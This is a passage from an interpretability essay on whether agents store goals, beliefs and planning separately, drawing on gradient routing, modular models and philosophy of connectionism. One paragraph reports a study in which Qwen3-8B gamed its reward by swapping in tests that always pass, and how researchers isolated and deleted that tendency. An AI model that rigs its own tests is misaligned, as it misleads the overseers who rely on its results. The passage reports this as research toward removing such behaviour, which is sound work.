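Gradient routing requires only that some of the training data be labelled. Ordinary training computes a gradient for every weight, which indicates how a small change to that weight would affect the error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) set some of these gradients to zero, depending on the example, so that chosen examples can change only chosen parts of the network. All parts still contribute to the output.

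They first used it on a network that compressed images of digits into 32 numbers and then restored them. The digits 0 to 4 could shape only the first 16 numbers, and 5 to 9 only the rest. To check for leakage, the researchers trained a separate decoder to restore every digit from the second half alone. It succeeded with 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The check is demanding because a network trained on only one set of digits normally encodes the other set quite well.

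In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured leakage by training a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, confining the labelled Spanish text to a small part of the network, and later deleting that part. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled and could change any part of the network. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is this equivalent number of tokens divided by the number of unlabelled tokens, or about 0.007. It stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. In a larger model that confined biology in the same way, the separation was equivalent to losing 5 to 6 per cent of the training compute.

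The results also hold in larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a language model a removable module for each of several topics and compared it with separate models that had never seen the excluded topics. Each score is the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance. On children's stories, the modular model scored 0.94 on general text and 0.95 on topics whose module was switched on, while the separate models scored 0.96 on both. The modular model still scored 0.61 on one topic with that topic's module off. Most of that is general skill with language, since a model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65. The modular models performed close to the separate ones from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the largest sizes had only one run each.

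In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate a tendency to cheat, which is closer to a goal than a subject such as virology is. Their model, Qwen3-8B, solved arithmetic puzzles by returning a solution along with code to test it, and it could earn full reward by replacing the test with one that always passed. The researchers added two sets of units to the model. When a monitor caught this trick in a run, training on that run could change only the second set. With both sets on, the model cheated in up to 38 per cent of runs. After the researchers deleted the second set, it hardly cheated and solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When every run could change both sets, the model still cheated in about 22 per cent of runs after the deletion, so restricting the caught runs to the second set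 made the difference.

Agents trained with this separation often did worse at the intended task than agents trained with a penalty for cheating. Ward and colleagues suggest that useful skills can end up in the set they later delete, because ordinary runs change both sets.

Routing has a more basic difficulty with goals and beliefs. It sorts by example, so it needs examples that belong to only one part. Every run of the steering agent uses both g and b, so no set of runs concerns the belief alone. Cloud and colleagues did train an agent with one module for reaching diamonds and another for reaching ghosts, and could steer it to the diamonds by favouring the first module. But each module received the whole grid and helped to choose the moves, so each was a complete policy for its target rather than a goal that a shared planner could combine with new beliefs. Interchange intervention training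 doesn't need separate examples for each part, because a swap changes a single variable inside a run.

### Penalising long connections

A third approach is to penalise each connection in the network according to its strength and length, without specifying the variables or the data. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, did this with small game-playing agents. They gave every unit a position on a plane and moved units during training to shorten the important connections. The networks broke up into visible clusters, but by the time these appeared, the agents' success rates had fallen by 11.4 and 12.5 per cent in two games with moving obstacles and by 0.8 per cent in a game where the agent had to walk to the correct one of two keys. Training took 17 per cent longer on average.

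One cluster handled movement up and down and another handled movement left and right, so the clusters did not correspond to a goal, a world model and a planner. In the key game, both clusters used the identity of the target key, however strong the penalty. A penalty on connections should be expected to produce this result, because it groups units that work together. An agent has to combine its goal with its beliefs to choose a move, so the clusters that incur the smallest penalty are small agents that each do everything for one axis of movement.

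Other attempts to encourage clusters were less successful. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that penalising connections between predefined groups of units lowers accuracy without giving the groups meaningful roles. Roland and colleagues cite a finding that such a penalty made circuits smaller but no more specialised.

### Agents assembled from named parts

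The most direct way to separate the parts is to build them as different pieces of software, as many recent systems do with the world model, the objective and the planner. An encoder turns a camera image into a list of numbers, and the world model predicts how the list will change under a series of actions. The objective is the distance between the predicted list and the encoded image of the goal. The planner searches for actions that make this distance small.

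In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement to vary the world model and the planner separately. The standard planner proposed 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the best predicted results, proposed new ones near those, and repeated this 30 times. The researchers first replaced the learned world model with the simulator, so every prediction was exact. They then restored the learned model and improved the search instead, starting it from actions in a similar recorded demonstration and adding a learned score for how well actions suited the start and the goal.

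| Task | Learned world model, standard search | Exact predictions, standard search | Learned world model, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 94.7% |
| Crossing two rooms | 87.7% | 85.5% | 99.2% |

The search was the weaker part. With exact predictions, the agent failed 139 times on the cube task, and in 127 of these failures neither of the two recorded searches had considered any series of actions that would have reached the goal. The experiment did not test the fourth combination, exact predictions with guided search, so it does not show whether the two improvements would add up. But because the parts were separate, the researchers could replace one, leave the other alone and find out which was at fault, which nobody has managed with the Sokoban network.

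Even when a belief module and a planner are separate, the module's accuracy depends partly on which planner uses it. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used one fixed world model to rank plans for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, then carried out each plan from the same saved state. The correlation between the predicted and real rankings was 0.41 for actions from old recordings, 0.28 for plans from a learned proposer, and −0.03, no better than chance, for plans from a long search. During one such search, the real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and was 23.4 after 90, while the predicted error kept falling. The search had found plans whose low predicted error came from the world model's mistakes.

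### When a module does more than its label

A module leaks when it does part of another module's labeled job. In agents built from named parts, either of two modules can do part of the other's job.

Even when the goal has its own module, it can affect what the world model learns to represent. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, trains its world model to predict rewards, values and moves, but not to reproduce the board or screen. Suppose an agent is driving in a town with four car parks, A to D. The drive ends when it enters any of them, and only A brings a reward. A world model trained to predict value must distinguish A from the rest, but its training doesn't require it to distinguish B, C and D from one another. If someone later changes the goal to B, the planner may be unable to tell B from C.

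Training the world model without rewards, as Gao and colleagues did, removes this cause, but the data still influences the model. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic World Modeling* that an agent's own experience makes its world model more accurate in the situations that matter for its decisions. A driver that always went to A would have a detailed model of the roads to A and a poor one of the roads to B, whatever the training objective.

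Beliefs can end up in the planner too. Liu and colleagues trained their proposer on recorded actions paired with the states they led to, so its weights hold facts about which actions lead where. The same is true of the learned score in the guided search. In one of the search's three settings, that score counts ten times as much as the world model's prediction, so the choice of action depends mostly on something outside the part labelled "world model".

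Learned planners of this kind can be very good. *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) tested four planners with the same world model on 16 block-pushing scenes. They solved 2, 7, 8 and 16 scenes. The best was a learned planner that used 5.7 seconds of computing time in total, while the others used 49 to 218 seconds. It had probably learned which pushes work instead of searching for them. The planners differed in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove this explanation, but it shows why engineers might accept some leakage.

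### Testing for leakage

One can test whether a planner contains beliefs of its own by giving it a false world model. Suppose the steering is normal, the goal is "right" and the world model wrongly predicts that the steering is reversed. A planner that relies on the world model will turn the wheel left, and the car will go left. If the car goes right anyway, the planner either has its own information about the steering or is ignoring the world model.

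A second run can confirm the result. This time the engineer actually reverses the steering, supplies a correct new world model and leaves the planner unchanged. The planner should adapt immediately if it has no beliefs of its own, but it will keep turning the wheel the old way if it has stored facts about the old steering.

An engineer could test whether a world model contains goals by training one for a driver rewarded at A and another for a driver rewarded at B, in the same town and with the same fixed encoder, and then swapping the two models. If each model holds only facts about the town, both drivers should do as well as before. If either does worse, a decoder like the one Cloud and colleagues used could help explain why by showing whether the first model's states still distinguish B from C. A trace of the goal alone would not prove harmful leakage, as the AND network showed.

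Exchanging world models trained for different goals requires a control, because two networks may represent the same facts in different coordinates. The control is to exchange two world models trained for the same goal from different random initializations. If that does just as much damage, the modules are simply incompatible, and the test provides no evidence about goals.

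## Whether the requirement excludes real but distributed agents

Engineers can build an agent with a separate module for each job, but an agent produced by ordinary training, or by evolution, may have no such modules. This suggests an objection to the whole requirement:

1. Whether a system is an agent depends on what it does across many situations.
2. A system can do all of it with goals and beliefs that overlap in the same parts.
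3. A test that demands separate parts therefore rejects some agents.

Philosophers had much the same argument about people around 1990, when psychologists were modelling human memory with neural networks, an approach called connectionism.

### A memory with no place for each belief

Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that common sense treats beliefs as functionally discrete. A man can forget that his car keys are in the refrigerator without forgetting anything else. He can also draw a conclusion from one belief without using another that supports it. For example, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. The butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and taken the morning train back, so either belief would show that he is lying. On the common-sense view, there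 is a fact about which belief Clouseau used to reach that conclusion.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It also correctly judged two statements it had not been trained on, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false). But no part of the network represented any one statement. Each answer depended on many of its 73 weights and biases, and each of those affected many other answers. Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask whether the network's knowledge that dogs have fur had played a part in some other answer.

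Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained one network on a set of statements and a second on the same set plus "Fish have eggs", and found that the two networks differed in many scattered places. The added statement may not explain these differences, because two networks trained on identical statements usually also differ widely if they start from different random weights.

They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs as common sense conceives of them do not exist, any more than phlogiston does. So they would reject the claim that behaviour is enough, at least for having beliefs.

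They also conceded that a network might store each statement separately in some hidden way, as a computer can scatter a sentence across its memory and still erase it without changing any other. They wrote that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but that critics had to show it was likely. Distributed alignment search now looks for such hidden codes in activations. Lasting beliefs are harder to find this way because a network keeps them in its weights. A person's belief that kangaroos are marsupials, for example, lasts even when they are thinking about something else.

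### Separate effects without separate places

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, replied that a belief can have its own effects without having its own part of the network. Geneticists say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia and treat it as one thing with a distinct role. The chemical structure that makes up the gene may have no distinct role in biochemistry, but nobody concludes that the gene doesn't exist. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a network as a counterexample. As Egan describes it, one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread across the network.

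A memory with four weights shows how this can work. Each question is a pattern of four inputs, and the answer is their weighted sum, where 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no information". The memory stores three facts with the weights 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. To delete the second fact, we change all four weights, to 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.

| Question | Inputs | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
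| Fact 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fact 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fact 3 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 | 1 |

Every weight has changed by 0.25, but the memory has lost only one fact. It even gives an answer to the question about Clouseau. The second fact doesn't affect the answer to a question about the first, because their input patterns are perpendicular.

A rotation would give each fact in this memory its own coordinate, so in that sense the memory isn't really distributed. It therefore meets the requirement if disjointness means only that each fact has its own direction, but not if each fact must have its own weights. It is an open question whether the network that judged statements about dogs and fish has such directions.

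Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it, a test that doesn't require locating the belief. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, illustrates this with someone who sees a car crash and dials 999. They wouldn't have called without believing there had been a crash, but they would have called even without believing that cats have fur. Stich objects that the test fails for Clouseau. Even if he used his belief about the train to reach his conclusion, without it he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion.

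An experimenter could avoid this by removing the train belief while keeping the hotel belief idle, as it was originally. But that requires being able to manipulate one belief without disturbing the other. A claim about which belief was the cause therefore depends on much of what disjointness requires, though the two beliefs need not have separate units.

Smolensky's coffee example, which Stich (1994) discusses in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, raises a harder problem. If we subtract a network's pattern for an empty cup from its pattern for a cup of coffee, the remainder represents coffee as a hot liquid touching china. If we subtract the pattern for an empty can from the pattern for a can of coffee, the remainder represents something more like dry granules. The network has a family of coffee patterns, none of which appears in every context. If an agent stored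 its goals this way, its pattern for "go right" would depend on its beliefs about the steering, and no fixed direction would set the goal in every run.

According to Ramsey and colleagues, Smolensky compared the older models of mind to classical mechanics and connectionist models to quantum mechanics. On that view, a causal model that includes a goal could closely approximate a network that contains no exact goal variable.

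### Whether behaviour is enough

At least on Stich's reading, Dennett's position makes the objection's starting point true almost by definition. If talk of beliefs and desires is a tool for predicting behaviour, nothing about a creature's mechanism could show that it lacks them, so long as it behaves appropriately. Disjointness would then be irrelevant to whether something is an agent. Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, define an optimiser by its internal search, so a lookup table that made the same choices would not count.

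Part of this disagreement is about words, and the rest depends on how many situations we consider. The four-entry steering table behaves exactly like a driver that plans, until the car starts pulling to one side. In a town with ten destinations and twenty roads that may each be open or closed, a table would need more than ten million entries. Nobody could fill it in by trial and error, so a driver that coped with every combination would almost certainly be working out its routes somehow.

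Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved how much follows about an agent's knowledge from competence of this kind. Their theorem has four conditions:

- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules do not change over time, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other;
- the agent sees the whole state, and its history and its current goal fully determine its action;
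- its goals include sequences of up to n sub-goals, where n is at least 2, and choices between such sequences;
- for each goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

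If P is 0.5 and n is 51, a perfect agent's choices reveal P to within 0.1. An agent half as successful as the best possible one gives the same guarantee when n is 101. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01 and n is 51, a perfect agent's choices may leave an error of 0.02, which is twice P.

The method gives the agent a series of dilemmas. Suppose turning the wheel right takes a car right 70 per cent of the time. We tell the driver to turn the wheel right 50 times, but first to bet on whether the car will go right more than k times. The driver's first action is the bet. A competent driver will bet on "more" when k is 20 and "not more" when k is 45, switching near 35. Dividing 35 by 50 gives the 70 per cent probability.

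Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method's average error was still low, and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The researchers also proved that no procedure can recover even rough limits on the probabilities from agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action.

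This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone doesn't determine an agent's goals, because here the researcher sets the goal and assumes that the agent is good at achieving it.

Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent plans with this model. Their method doesn't examine the agent's internals, so it would work equally well whether or not the network had separate parts. If a network meets the conditions, failing to find a world model inside it therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the information. This is the clearest reason not to treat separate storage as necessary for having a world model, at least in the thin sense of containing that information.

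They also criticise the use of interventions. They argue that anyone who expects behaviour to adjust correctly when a network's internal map changes has already assumed that the agent has a causal world model. This criticism applies to researchers who take the adjustment for granted, but not to a swap test, which measures whether behaviour adjusts correctly.

### Designs that merge goals and beliefs

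Some common designs don't obviously separate goals from beliefs. Q-learning, a standard method for training agents, estimates the total reward an agent can expect from taking each action in each state. Suppose a delivery to depot A earns a reward of 10 but the road is open only half the time, while a delivery to depot B always succeeds and earns 5. The agent stores a value of 5 for both. If it then learns that the road to A will always be open, it should prefer A. But it hasn't stored the reward and the chance of the road being open separately, so it can't recalculate the value and has to drive to A repeatedly until the value rises.

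Jessica Taylor suggests in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that apparent "value components" of the human brain may resemble a function that mixes values with facts. The requirement reasonably excludes the delivery agent. That agent does well while nothing changes, but it has a habit rather than a goal by the test that psychologists use on rats in mazes.

A value function that also takes the goal as input is harder to dismiss. If it performed well on enough long goals, it would meet the theorem's conditions, and someone could work out from its choices how the roads work. But its activations might hold only the values of actions, with the facts about the roads spread through the weights. Such an agent could pursue new destinations in a town it knew, yet a search for a separate world model in its activations would fail.

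Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, merges goals and beliefs largely in its notation. It describes organisms as acting to make their predictions come true, and it writes preferences as expectations. A driver who wants to go right expects to go right, and turns the wheel to remove any mismatch. Computer versions still commonly keep preferred outcomes in one table and the effects of actions in another, and an engineer can edit either alone. Even where a single expectation serves as both goal and belief, its response to evidence can show which it mainly is. When the car drifts left, an ordinary forecast changes to fit the evidence, whereas a preference stays the same and the driver turns the wheel.

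Shard theory, a hypothesis about what reinforcement learning produces, describes an agent as a collection of drives. Each drive influences the agent's choices in the kinds of situation where it earned reward in the past. The maze network that sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner could be an agent of this sort. If so, a search for its one current goal would fail, which would be evidence against the three-part description of the network but not against its being an agent. A causal model with a separate strength for each drive might succeed, and each strength could have its own block. If each drive also included its own knowledge of how to reach its target, the drives would be separate from one another, but goals and beliefs would still be merged within each drive.

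None of these designs proves that an agent can be fully flexible with no separation by unit or direction, but a simpler one does. In it, the driver stores the number 2g + b in a single unit, and its later layers turn the wheel right if the number is 1 or 2.

| Goal g | Belief b | Number stored | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (left) | 0 (normal) | 0 | turn the wheel left |
| 0 (left) | 1 (reversed) | 1 | turn the wheel right |
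| 1 (right) | 0 (normal) | 2 | turn the wheel right |
| 1 (right) | 1 (reversed) | 3 | turn the wheel left |

Copying the unit's value from another run transfers the belief along with the goal, so it gives the predicted action in only eight of the sixteen pairings. No linear recoding can separate the two, because the unit has only one dimension. In binary, however, the first digit of the value is the goal and the second is the belief. Swapping one digit always gives a value that the network also produces on some ordinary input, and all sixteen swaps succeed. With only four values, the later layers could be called a lookup table, but the same code could combine ten destinations with 1,024 sets of open roads. The later layers would then have to extract the destination and the open roads from the value to find a route.

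The objection therefore succeeds against the versions of disjointness that allow only units or directions. It is less clear how often the objection matters for trained agents. Small recurrent networks sometimes combine variables non-linearly, but the map in the language model that navigates grids may only appear non-linear because of how researchers built their linear probe.

Some merging of goals and beliefs would make sense even where a network could keep them separate. *Orthogonality is Expensive* describes full separation of goals from intelligence as one end of a trade-off, with different architectures at different points along it. An agent can save effort by learning a ready-made response to a recurring pattern instead of staying completely general. Goals and beliefs would then probably be most thoroughly merged in the situations an agent meets most often, which are also the easiest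 for researchers to test.

### The obliqueness argument

Taylor's essay gives a more general reason to doubt that agents divide neatly. Taylor opposes the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that pursuing one goal intelligently is no harder than pursuing another, apart from the difficulty of the goal itself. Taylor argues that agents tend to have "oblique" components, which change with more thought but don't all converge on the same point, rather than values that are independent of intelligence and beliefs that converge as intelligence grows.

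One argument starts from the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty, which is to take the action with the highest total when the value of each outcome is multiplied by its probability and the results are added up. Suppose two drivers must each choose between a bridge and a tunnel on a day that may be dry or icy. The second driver gives ice twice the odds that the first does, but cares half as much about what happens on icy days.

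| | Chance of ice | Bridge: value if dry, if icy | Tunnel: value if dry, if icy | Expected value of bridge | Expected value of tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First driver | 1/2 | 10, 2 | 5, 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Second driver | 2/3 | 10, 1 | 5, 2.5 | 4 | 3.33 |

Both drivers take the bridge. The second driver's totals are always two thirds of the first's, so the two would agree about any other route as well. Taylor concludes that if beliefs depend on intelligence, values are unlikely to be independent of it, because some belief can always be traded for some value.

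That conclusion goes beyond the arithmetic, which concerns only behaviour. A network's internals may determine which driver it is. If one block holds the chance of ice and other layers multiply it by a value, that block contains either 1/2 or 2/3. If the network stores only the products, its internals may not determine this, and a researcher who reported its belief about ice would be choosing one of many equally good descriptions. The disjointness requirement would correctly rule out that report.

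Taylor also points to logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among programs. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and nothing forces their probabilities to settle on particular numbers, but the algorithm still adjusts them over time to fit the other probabilities it assigns. If some of these statements were about how good various outcomes are, the algorithm's values would change as it reasoned. Taylor finds no component in it that works like a fixed set of values.

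This argument is about what stays fixed as an agent thinks, whereas disjointness is about where an agent stores things at a given moment. A driver might change its destination every time it learned something about the town and still keep the destination in a separate block of its network throughout. So logical induction could support everything Taylor says about values without bearing on the requirement.

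Another of Taylor's arguments comes closer. Agents express their goals in terms of what they think exists, and those terms can change as they learn. If a driver stores its destination as a position on its internal map and then redraws the map, the same position may mean a different place. Disjoint blocks guarantee that the goal and the map can each be set independently, but the goal's meaning still depends on the map, so nobody could tell what the goal was without reading the map.

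Wei Dai commented on the essay that aligning AI with human values seems as important as ever, as long as superintelligent systems do not all end up with the same values. That comment concerns what people should do and does not address whether agents divide into parts. On whether they do, Taylor admits that it is hard even to say how to measure obliqueness, and makes a rough guess that intelligence and values are three degrees apart. Selectivity might be a modest substitute for such a measure, since it shows how much changing a supposed goal also disturbs the beliefs in a particular network.

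### Reading the test as sufficient

Defenders of the requirement can accept that distributed agents exist and still keep the test. They can treat passing it as good evidence that a network has a separate goal, belief and planner, and treat failing it as leaving open whether the network is an agent. A network that passes would still need the further checks on dormant pathways and on blocks that hold a whole policy.

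Failing the requirement is weaker evidence against agency if fewer real agents have separable parts. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of agents pass and 5 per cent of non-agents do. Starting from even odds, a pass raises the probability that a network is an agent to 92 per cent, and a failure lowers it to 30 per cent. If only 20 per cent of agents pass, a pass still raises it to 80 per cent, but a failure lowers it only to 46 per cent. Nobody knows the real rates, and researchers have closely examined too few trained agents to estimate them.

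This reading limits the test's use for safety. A company could not use a failed search to argue that its model has no goals of its own, since a distributed goal would produce the same result. But replacing a model's goal does require some kind of separability, whether or not agency in general requires it, because there must be a fixed way to change the goal and leave the beliefs alone.

### Looser versions and what they let back in

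Another response is to relax the requirement enough for distributed agents to meet it, but each way of relaxing it also allows some false mapping that the strict version excluded.

| Relaxation | Agents it would accept | False mapping it readmits |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks may overlap slightly | those that store many features in few dimensions | one in which two variables together look like a third |
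| Swaps need only succeed most of the time | those whose goal pattern varies with context | one that labels the plan as the goal |
| Variables need be separate at only one step | those that merge or move variables later | one that finds a goal and a belief in a lookup table |
| Any recoding is allowed if swaps produce only ordinary states | those that combine variables in one number | one that computes the goal from the plan and the belief |

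The danger of slight overlap depends on how many variables are active. A limit of 0.5 would allow the earlier example of three variables in two dimensions, where setting two of them looks the same as setting the third. A limit of 0.1 excludes this case, but in a large layer 100 other features may be active at once. If each overlaps the signal by 0.1 with a random sign, the combined disturbance is typically about 0.1 × √100 = 1, as large as the signal.

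Accepting approximate success is risky when the test inputs are unbalanced. Suppose 90 per cent of runs have normal steering, and a researcher mistakes the plan's block for the goal's. A swap still gives the predicted action whenever the base and source runs share a belief. That happens in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of randomly chosen pairs, so the false mapping would pass a threshold of 80 per cent. The researcher can easily catch this mistake by scoring the pairs with different beliefs separately. The false mapping gets none of them right, whereas a goal pattern that varies a little with context should still get most of them right.

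If the variables need to be separate at only one step, the input layer will usually meet the requirement, as it does in the steering lookup table. The researcher can prevent this by requiring separation at the last step before the plan forms, where the lookup table has no separate blocks of units for the goal and the belief. But an agent that merges its goal and belief just before planning would again fail the requirement.

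Requiring ordinary states allows the driver that stores 2g + b, but it also allows the network that stores only its plan and its belief. Recoding that network's units as (p XOR b, b) still works, because every swap leaves the units in a combination they already have on some ordinary input. To tell the two networks apart, a researcher has to examine the later layers. The driver's later layers still have to combine the goal with the belief to choose an action, whereas the other network's later layers only read the plan from its unit, and the goal appears only in the recoding.

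Adopting several relaxations together is riskier than adopting one, because the remedies depend on each other. For example, scoring pairs by belief works only if the researcher knows the belief in each run. The researcher can tell this from the input in the steering example, but would have to read it from a block if the agent forms its own beliefs. If that block may overlap with the goal block, an error in the supposed goal can also distort the scores meant to detect that error.
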